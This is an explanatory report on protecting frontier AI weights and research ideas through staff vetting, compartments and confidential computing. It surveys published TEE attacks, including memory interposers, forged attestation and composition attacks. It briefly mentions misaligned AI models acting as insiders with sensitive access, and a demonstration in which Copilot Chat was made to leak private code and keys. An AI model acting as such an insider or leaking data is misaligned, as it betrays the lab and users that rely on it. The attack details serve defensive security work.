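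- Illinois's BIPA requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue over violations. It matters for any site with biometric door locks.

California also voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A San Francisco lab can therefore forbid a former custodian to reveal secrets but generally can't stop that person from working for a competitor, which makes the draft's restrictions on former employees weaker than they look.

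### Government vetting and foreign staff

The main argument for government help with vetting is that private background checks are weakest against the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites insider recruitment and deceptive applications for remote jobs as signs that ordinary checks may miss people working for a state. It adds that companies without suitable vetting cannot bid for classified contracts or receive classified threat warnings.

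But clearances also fail. The FBI's Robert Hanssen and the Defense Intelligence Agency's Ana Montes were cleared American citizens who each spied for a foreign government for well over a decade. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. Government vetting would reduce the risk, but a lab would still need short access lists and two-person rules.

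A stronger objection is that a lab requiring security clearances for its most important work could lose some of its best researchers. Foreign employees do much of the research at American labs, and Department of Defense rules for industry allow non-citizens only a "limited access authorization" instead of a clearance. The SL5 draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

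The American government can abruptly cut off foreign employees' access to a lab's models, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days.

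A week before that letter, a presidential memorandum had told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to build security partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Homeland Security Newswire argues for a published framework based on the risk of each person's access instead of a ban by nationality. That is the better approach, because a nationality ban would not have excluded Hanssen or Montes, who were both US citizens. Foreign governments can still put pressure on an employee's relatives at home, which is a good reason for extra checks.

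The UK Government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) allows accredited contractors to sponsor their own employees for national security vetting. A similar arrangement for AI labs is a possible compromise, in which the lab would choose whom to put forward and the state would run the checks. Some labs and researchers will resist this because it would also give the state a say in who works on the most valuable models.

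### Watching people who already have access

Vetting covers a person only up to the day of the check, so insider-threat programmes look for problems that arise later by combining computer logs with information from managers, personnel staff and building security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) includes the executive order and minimum standards that US agencies' programmes are based on. Pre-employment screening is only one of seven elements in the model used by the NPSA, Britain's protective security authority.

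The SL5 draft calls for labs to run a programme of this kind, with the power to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Most alarms will be false. If two of a lab's 2,000 employees are spies, and monitoring flags one of them along with 2% of everyone else, investigators will have about 41 people to look into, 40 of them innocent. They need a discreet way to clear people, or the programme will harm morale more than it hinders foreign intelligence services.

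NIST cites compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as lasting resentment or conflict with colleagues. Watching for these signs may help a lab identify an angry employee, but a planted agent has good reason to avoid showing them. It can also make a legitimate critic look like a threat. A lab that monitors staff for discontent should therefore give them a protected way to raise concerns outside the monitoring team.

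Monitoring for insider threats should cover AI models as well as people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that models, like human insiders, increasingly have authorised access to sensitive documents, networks and staff.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A lab can keep weights on a few machines and count the people who can reach them, but it can't do that with a training method, which exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

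A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model. Stealing a better training method can improve every model the thief trains later, provided they have the chips and engineers to use it.

The RAND study, published on 20 July 2026, sorts its 44 attacks into the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Besides friendly conversations and reading over someone's shoulder, the attacks specific to ideas are:

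- learning secrets from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, tampered open-source software or former employees. They were most worried about attacks through people. Many leaks through people happen without malice, such as when a researcher enjoying a technical conversation at a conference reveals too much.

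Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the core of their five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level adds to the one below.

| Level | How the lab separates ideas | Examples of other rules |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Basic account security and monitoring of laptops |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Security training; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
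| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, member lists and separate non-disclosure agreements | Background screening; clear desks; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Travel approval; reporting of relationships; searches on leaving secure areas; remote work only from approved offices |
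| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest lines from a project that its user isn't allowed to see. The study cites a 2025 demonstration in which researchers made GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and access keys from private repositories. A lab therefore has to limit each assistant to what its user is allowed to access.

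At ISL4, the study also recommends canary traps, which give different people slightly different versions of a secret so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. A lab could alter a training recipe this way, but it would have to ensure that no one mistakenly ran an altered version on 100,000 GPUs.

### What the rules cost researchers

Compartments work by preventing conversations, and some of those conversations would have been useful. A group of 60 researchers contains 1,770 possible pairs. If the lab splits it into six compartments of ten, the number of pairs who can talk freely is:

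6 × (10 × 9 ÷ 2) = 270

A leaker now knows about a sixth of the work, but 85% of the possible conversations can no longer happen. Losing them hurts AI research in particular, because a change to the training data may make sense only to someone who also knows the model's design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ISL5 ban on working across compartments especially difficult for this reason.

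Nobody seems to have measured how much the rules slow a lab down. The RAND study is based on the views of 20 experts, gathered at a May 2025 workshop or in writing, and on follow-up interviews. Only one expert listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is a better guide to the threats than to the burden on researchers. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and that the strictest measures were costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the cost for a particular company. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielding and soundproofing necessary, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted their value.

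Labs already use milder forms of compartmentalisation. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which required staff working on its o1 model to check that colleagues were in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. A frontier lab can therefore restrict a major project and still finish it, though this example doesn't show how much the restrictions slowed the work.

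A rough calculation gives a sense of the stakes. Halving the computing power needed every eight months, the rate given earlier, amounts to about a threefold gain each year. If compartments slowed that progress by a tenth, the lab's gain would be:

3^0.9 ≈ 2.7

A rival that stole all of the year's ideas would get the full threefold gain without doing the research. On those numbers, a 10% slowdown is worth accepting for a good chance of preventing the theft. If the rules halved the rate of progress, the gain would fall to about 1.7 times, and a less careful competitor could overtake the lab without stealing anything.

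The effect on morale is harder to measure, but travel bans, searches and on-site housing would drive some researchers away, and they would take their knowledge with them. A lab can limit the damage by reserving ISL4 and ISL5 for a few projects and lifting the restrictions when a secret loses its value. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them, and keeping a compartment closed after that slows the lab's own researchers without protecting anything.

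## Running models inside confidential computing

On an ordinary machine, server administrators can read the model weights in memory, so an access list of 30 people is misleading if it omits them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent administrators from reading the weights. RAND's experts did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024, but the hardware has advanced by two generations since then.

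### From power-on to loaded weights

The best-documented version combines NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or AMD processors. NVIDIA has published few details of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. Starting a protected machine takes six steps:

1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, never receives.
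2. An administrator switches the GPU to its protected mode and resets it. As the GPU restarts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. A firewall then cuts the host off from the GPU's protected memory and nearly all of its control settings.
3. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
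4. Both chips produce attestation reports. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes, and recording hashes during start-up is called measured boot. The processor signs the results. The GPU signs similar records of its firmware, using a key that traces back to one fused into the chip at the factory.
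5. A verifier checks the signatures, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificates and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If everything matches, the lab's key service releases the key to the weights.
6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them and encrypts them again for the GPU. It leaves them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that both can reach. The GPU copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them there.

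The weights then stay unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU computes. The firewall keeps software out, and the memory sits inside the chip's package, where probing it would be difficult and could destroy the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the design as protection against software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a device that records traffic on the circuit board. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, although RAND's SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that include physical protection.

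### What the host administrator can still see and do

An administrator can still cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to start the machine. Confidential computing therefore helps protect against theft but does little to prevent sabotage of a training run.

The administrator can also see how much encrypted data moves and when. The baseboard management controller, which can reach almost everything on an ordinary server, gets only basic health information about a protected GPU. The GPU's hardware debugging port is closed.

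Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in an H100's control space from the host. In protected mode, 1,042 positions still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what all of them do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matter.

The same researchers found that the link encrypts the contents of the GPU's management commands but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, so an administrator can follow which stage a command has reached. By changing that information, the administrator might also make commands repeat, disappear or run in a different order. This resembles the composition attacks that the SL5 draft warns about. However, it affects management commands and not the model's own calculations. Those calculations pass through closed NVIDIA software that Gu and colleagues could not fully examine. They reported their findings to NVIDIA,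 and none of the findings exposed weights.

A cluster administrator may have a much easier way in. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across a cluster. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full control over it. The software inside the machine allows this access, so it can happen without any hardware failure.

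Their solution is to attest the individual application as well as the virtual machine, and to give the key only to the application. They also disable the functions that would copy the application's memory to a file. The extra check added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation that already took 1.16 seconds. A lab could go further and build its virtual machines with no way to log in, which would fit the SL5 draft's ban on interactive sessions in a Weight Enclave.

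### Three ways to include the accelerator

The steps above need TEEs on both the CPU and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compared this design with two others in June 2025.

| Design | Where the weights are readable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's TEE alone | Accelerator | The accelerator has to obtain the key and handle all the confidential data itself |
| Processor's TEE and accelerator's TEE | Processor's TEE and accelerator | A flaw in either can expose the weights |
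| Accelerator attached to a processor's TEE | Processor's TEE, the connection and the accelerator | Data crosses between the chips unencrypted |

Using the accelerator alone is the most attractive design for SL5. The host only passes along encrypted files, so an intruder who breaks into the processor's TEE still cannot read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this protection, with data staying encrypted until it reaches the accelerator. NVIDIA's design falls short of that goal because it first decrypts the weights in the processor's TEE.

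Operators can use accelerators that have no TEE of their own by attaching them to a processor's TEE. One way is to reserve certain processor cores and memory regions so that only code in the TEE can reach the accelerator. Another is to use the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which is simpler but adds an operating system and its services to the software that an attacker might exploit. Both methods can hinder a remote intruder but would not stop a technician from probing the connection between the chips.

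### What each generation of hardware protects

The June 2025 paper leaves out the links between accelerators, which carry pieces of the model. NVIDIA's accelerator generations differ most in how they protect these links.

| Hardware | Processor-to-GPU link | Links between GPUs | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | None in use | 1 GPU |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | Encrypted | Unencrypted | 8 GPUs |
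| Blackwell, with an Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

Eight GPUs are not many for a frontier model. A Blackwell B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory:

8 × 183 gigabytes = 1,464 gigabytes

The 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples would not fit. The operator could reduce it to 1 terabyte by storing each weight in half a byte, or split it between two machines and accept a slow connection between them.

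Many Blackwell GPUs are also in machines that can't support the two-TEE design. The GB300 rack described at the start pairs them with NVIDIA's Grace processors, and NVIDIA lists no confidential computing for Grace in its comparison with the newer Vera processor. A lab with these racks would therefore need different machines to use the design.

Vera Rubin removes both obstacles. VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the processors, the GPUs and the links between them. With 288 gigabytes per GPU, one rack has:

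72 × 288 gigabytes ≈ 20.7 terabytes

That is enough for ten copies of the example model. The platform was in production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA promises near-normal speed, but outside researchers do not seem to have published measurements yet.

Another improvement, a standard called TDISP, would let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link, without a bounce buffer. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary circuits, but the processor, firmware and operating system must also support the standard. Linux gained the first parts of that support in February 2026, but in June the vendor Tinfoil (2026) still described TDISP as a future solution.

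Other accelerator makers offer less support for confidential computing, or have published less about it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reported that Google's TPUs did not support it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) has since announced new confidential-computing products across Google Cloud's hardware, so buyers should check what each chip now supports. AMD has concentrated on open standards for connecting the chips in its Helios rack. Amazon designed the Nitro System beneath its cloud servers to give its own operators no access. An outside firm reviewed that design, but Nitro does not by itself give an accelerator a TEE.

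These differences matter because some labs use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. A thief will target the copy with the weakest protection, so a lab should keep its most sensitive model off any platform that cannot protect it.

### How much slower a protected model runs

Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published in June by the company Confidential.ai. They used one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs, so each comparison isolates the effect of protection on performance.

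| Model | Workload | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1 | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests | 1 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Modified software, 1 to 32 requests | 1 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Modified software, 32 requests | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Modified software, 32 requests | 8 | About 3% |
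| Qwen3.5-397B | Modified software, 32 requests with long inputs | 8 | 11% at 4,000 input tokens, 2% at 32,000 |

The software makes an enormous difference to the bill. If a service needs 10,000 GPUs without protection, a 3% loss means buying about 310 more to serve the same customers. With a 35% loss, it needs:

10,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15,400 GPUs

That is 5,400 more. Changing the software is the better option, although the changes were not yet standard in the main serving programs when Asad and Grunseid tested them.

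NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a similar best case, with a protected system reaching 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in reporting a low overhead, and researchers elsewhere have measured much higher ones. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, a Hopper GPU, and found a throughput overhead of 63% with one request at a time, falling to 35% with 64. These results are compatible because the H200 test used a small model, short inputs and software without the Blackwell team's changes. A lab that installs standard software should expect an overhead closer to those measured on the H200.

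Confidential inference is also used in production. NVIDIA reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple's customers, now uses protected Blackwell GPUs in Google Cloud.

### Why frequent crossings cost so much

Calculation inside a protected GPU runs at almost full speed. The delays come when commands or data pass between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

To produce text, a server works in steps, each adding one token to every answer in progress. In every step, the processor sends the GPU many commands. On a B200, protection raised the time for each command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of 12.25. One widely used serving program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands per step with a model of 9 billion weights:

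185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

Protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without it, making the step about 50% longer. This delay stays roughly the same when the server handles more requests at once, while the step itself gets longer. It adds only 15% to a 15-millisecond step. Protection therefore slows a busy server with a large model by a smaller percentage than a lightly used server with a small one.

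A program can also bundle many commands into one. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, the protected GPU took 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one when it received the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it received them as a bundle. Bundling matters even more on an eight-GPU machine, where each command took about 31 microseconds.

Qwen3-8B had a different problem. Serving software normally sends each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step, but in protected mode the GPU has to wait for the transfer to finish. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and drew less power because it was idle more often. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate worker so that the GPU could continue. Nemotron lost little performance because its design already prevented this overlap, even without protection.

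The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce with software. Encryption cut the speed of these links by 10–18% and made small transfers about four times slower. GPUs exchange more data when more of them share each calculation. MiniMax-M2.7 lost half as much speed on four GPUs as on eight, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. Operators should therefore run a protected model on no more GPUs than it needs.

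The exchanges are heaviest while the model reads a request. With a fixed input of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its speed when it wrote 256 tokens and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. Confidential computing therefore slows a chatbot that writes long answers less than a classifier that reads a page and returns a few words.

Loading a model is also slower. In one test, confidential computing cut the processor-to-GPU transfer speed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, filling a B200 GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory would take 52 seconds instead of about four. That delay hardly matters for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

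### Training is a different problem

Asad and Grunseid also trained two models on the eight-GPU server. A training step for a conventional model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without, an increase of 13%. Protection added 11% for a model of about 43 billion weights that uses only part of its network for each token. It added 24% in a run with 8-bit numbers, which their headline range of 10–13% excludes. Even without protection, that run was slower than the 16-bit version, so it may not represent a well-tuned system.

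At $4.8 million a day for the 100,000-GPU cluster, a 90-day run that took 13% longer would cost:

90 × 0.13 × $4.8 million ≈ $56 million

It would also finish almost 12 days later. A lab might well accept that to protect a model it expects a state to try to steal. But the figure comes from one server, whereas a frontier cluster would need 12,500, and most of the unsolved problems arise between servers.

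**Traffic between machines.** In an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode on the Blackwell server blocked this, so data had to go through the processors and bounce buffers at each end. That route carries about 10 gigabytes, or 80 gigabits, per second for each GPU. If the network normally gives each GPU 400 gigabits per second, the traffic takes five times as long. For a training step that spends a fifth of its time on such traffic:

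0.8 + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8

The step would take 80% longer. This estimate is rough because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but it suggests their 10–13% figure is far too low for a large cluster.

Vera Rubin's larger protected group reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Training the two-trillion-weight model involves about 22 terabytes of data, with 18 for the weights and running averages and about 4 for the latest update at two bytes per weight. That already exceeds one rack's 20.7 terabytes, and a lab would use many racks for speed anyway. NVIDIA offers network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second for these racks but advertises 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity for each GPU, so the network cards would have to encrypt much of the traffic themselves. TDISP could eventually bring those cards inside the protected boundary.

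**Attestation across a cluster.** Checking 12,500 machines one after another, at 1.16 seconds each, would take about four hours. Running many verifiers in parallel would reduce this to minutes. The bigger difficulty is that the standard checks contact NVIDIA's online services for lists of revoked certificates and approved firmware. A network built to the SL5 draft has no internet connection, so the lab would have to keep its own copies and update them through its staging area. If those copies were out of date, the cluster might accept a chip that NVIDIA no longer trusted.

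**Checkpoints.** Encryption should not slow these down much. If 1,000 GPUs each save a share of an 18-terabyte checkpoint, each has to send 18 gigabytes:

18 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per second = 1.8 seconds

The machines must encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the TEE, but a replacement machine must be able to decrypt it after a failure. A copy of the key must therefore survive the loss of the machine that made it.

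**Debugging and interpretability.** Protected mode turns off performance counters and detailed timers, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is computing. Engineers use the same tools to find out why a run is slow. NVIDIA has a development mode that keeps the encryption on but leaves the counters available. A lab could use this mode on a small model with no secrets, but the lab's key service should not release protected weights to a machine running in it. Interpretability researchers would have to run their analysis inside the TEE, much as they would in any Weight Enclave.

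Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover training, but they mention two ways to protect a model before it goes into service. A lab can train it on tightly secured ordinary machines, then encrypt the result and destroy every readable copy, or it can train inside TEEs from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. The second approach suits SL4 and SL5 better, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it publicly on a frontier-scale cluster. The first is more realistic for a large run starting soon, and isolated networks and strict access rules would protect the weights until training ends.

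### Knowing what the approved code does

Attestation, like a code signature, identifies a program without proving that it is safe. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that a trusted computer's guarantee applies to a correctly constructed program. If an engineer adds a line that writes pieces of the weights to an ordinary log file, and the lab approves the program without noticing, every attestation will succeed while the weights leak.

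The first defence is to have people check the source code to confirm that it uses the weights only for the intended work. The processor runs an executable file, which programs called build tools make from the source code, and an attacker who controls those tools can add code that no reviewer sees. In a 2016 conference talk, researchers showed that tools for building one kind of TEE program were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

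A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering easier to catch:

1. Reviewers approve a particular version of the source code.
2. Two teams build it independently, on separate machines.
3. Each team computes a hash of the finished image, the file that the TEE will load.
4. If the hashes match, the lab adds that value to the list its verifier accepts.

The hashes match only if the two images are identical bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a file that records when it was created. The teams have to remove these differences at every stage, from the program to its package to the final image. If they can't, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the executable file with the source code, but that takes more work and is more prone to error.

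Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a second build by a separate team mainly for cases where the model's owner, the cloud company and the customer don't trust one another. A lab that owns its data centre plays at least two of those roles, but it should still do the second build. Otherwise, one corrupt engineer with control of the only build machine could bypass the two-person rule that protects the weights everywhere else. The two teams should also get their tools from separate sources, because if both used the same tampered tool, their builds would still match.

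A smaller program is easier to check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also suggest a general-purpose loader that can run many models, so the lab can replace a model without approving new code. This works well for a stable service, but research code changes too often. A loader that accepts any signed program only shifts the job of checking the code to whoever signs it.

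When the lab fixes a dangerous flaw in an image, it also needs to remove the old image's hash from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to reach the weights.

Much of the firmware and software that controls NVIDIA's GPUs is closed-source, so customers can confirm that it came from NVIDIA but cannot review the code. A lab that wants SL5 protection would need to negotiate access to the source code or rely on someone else who has it.

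## What confidential computing does not stop

Even a complete review of NVIDIA's code would leave a gap in the hardware underneath it. NVIDIA's design needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own TEE. Both companies' threat models, which describe the attackers their products should resist, largely exclude physical attacks, and neither company promises that its TEE will withstand someone who can open the server. RAND's SL4 and SL5 and version 0.1 of the SL5 draft, from March 2026, all assume an attacker may get that close.

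The exclusions also cover some software attacks. The TDXRay research showed that a host can trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine is using on an Intel processor. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD places all such techniques outside its own threat model and leaves software developers to guard against them, for example by writing code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

### Cheap devices between the processor and its memory

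An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot on the motherboard, where it can record or alter the traffic. Researchers have published four interposer attacks on TEEs since late 2025. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs; Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines; and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

WireTap and Battering RAM came first and worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM's cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. The university notes that Intel and AMD had fixed the team's earlier attack, BadRAM, with software, but that Battering RAM exposes a weakness in the hardware.

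*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, extended the threat to current DDR5 servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited a cost of about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an estimate that the attack takes three minutes.

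These attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers changed the result at every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has told them that no update can change the encryption engine in existing chips.

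The newest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), uses $159 of parts to drop some writes to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were new. The processor can check that the data is properly encrypted but not that it is current. Someone needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, and an attacker who controls the host can then do the rest through software.

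| Attack | Affected TEEs | Equipment | Could it lead to forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on DDR4 servers | Up to $1,000 | Yes |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Under €50 | Yes, on Intel |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | $159 | Yes, on Intel TDX |

The last column should not give AMD's customers much comfort, because Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. DDRop had a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

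Intel's and AMD's responses have barely changed from one attack to the next. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and declined to list them as vulnerabilities. It kept that position for the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement. AMD said in both *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies also called DDRop out of scope.

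Intel recommended a stronger memory mode, cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode helps less against DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from starting their own and making it pass attestation as a trusted one.

### A forged attestation travels

Forged attestation is the most serious of these results for an AI lab because the lab's key service relies on attestation to decide which machines may receive the key to the weights. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for software running without any protection.

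A foreign intelligence service could buy the same model of server that an AI lab uses, take it apart in its own laboratory and use the extracted key to impersonate a genuine machine. Guards at the lab's data centre would never see the attack. The attacker would still have to reach the lab's key service, which an isolated network makes difficult, but one compromised computer on that network might be enough.

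NVIDIA's attestation didn't close this gap. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran an AI application without TEE protection.

Attestation can show what software a machine runs, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that attackers could redirect a connection from a genuine, attested server to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected the system Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

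The best available remedy is a list of the individual chips that the lab owns. Intel suggests that owners use the certificates of their own platforms this way, and Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are already adopting similar lists. For the 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs and two processors in each server, the list would have:

100,000 GPUs + (12,500 × 2) processors = 125,000 entries

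That is a small database. Repairs would change about 14 GPU entries a day, so the lab should require two people to approve each change. Otherwise, a single insider could add the attacker's machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related approach, in which the organisation that operates a machine vouches for it alongside the chip maker.

### Attacks that need no visit

Guards and chip lists do little against an attack that works entirely through software. Fabricked, an attack published in April 2026, gave a malicious host full access to the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time, could forge attestation reports and required no physical access. AMD issued fixes.

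Five months later, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack on the same internal connections in AMD's processors, with much the same results. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) had shown how to extract the secret behind a chip's attestation keys from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. That is worse than an ordinary software flaw because anyone who already has the secret still has it after an update.

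AMD treats attacks like Fabricked as flaws to fix, so a lab can recover if it installs updates quickly. A lab with an isolated network should prepare a way for firmware updates to skip the usual queue in its staging area while still requiring the same signatures and reviews.

### What can go wrong around the GPU

The interposers do not read a GPU's memory, which is inside the chip's package and has no slots for them. But the confidential virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration and holds the weights before the GPU receives them. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into this machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Their test server used SEV-SNP, the technology that Fabricked and Mior later broke.

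They also examined six kinds of traffic between the processor and an H100. Besides the readable information around management commands, they found several smaller leaks:

- Large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so a host could estimate how much data is moving.
- The host can watch the GPU erase its memory. It cannot change the erase commands, which carry signatures, but it might falsify the signal that the job is finished.
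- The host can tell when the GPU has recorded a memory error, though not what the error contains.

None of these leaks would give a thief the weights. Gu and colleagues write in their conference slides that the design protects bulk data "but not always the context around it". The false erase signal could matter when staff move a GPU from a sensitive job to a less sensitive one, so a full reset between jobs is a sensible precaution.

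The design protects the link between the processor and the GPU against the kind of replay used in DDRop. Each encrypted message uses a fresh counter value, and the receiver rejects old messages. Server memory has no equivalent check.

### Permitted operations that leak together

A host that cannot read the GPU's memory can still send work to the GPU. Signed code limits which operations the host can request, but the composition attacks described earlier use only approved operations.

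Suppose an approved operation checks whether a number in the model is above a limit. Engineers have good reasons for such a check, since unusually large numbers can be a sign that a training run is failing. A single answer reveals almost nothing. But an eight-bit weight has 256 possible values, and eight yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them:

2⁸ = 256

Each answer carries one bit, so an intruder who could choose the limits and repeat the check would need 16 trillion answers to copy the two-trillion-weight model. At a million answers per second, that would take 185 days, the same as copying the model through the 1-megabit connection. The outbound limit therefore still helps after a composition attack succeeds.

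Reviewing each operation separately cannot rule out such attacks. With 200 approved operations, the number of possible sequences of five is:

200⁵ = 320 billion

Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. The host processor is outside the trusted part of the system, so breaking its TEE would not expose the weights. An American lab is unlikely to buy Huawei chips, but the design shows other chip makers that an accelerator can protect weights without a trusted host processor.

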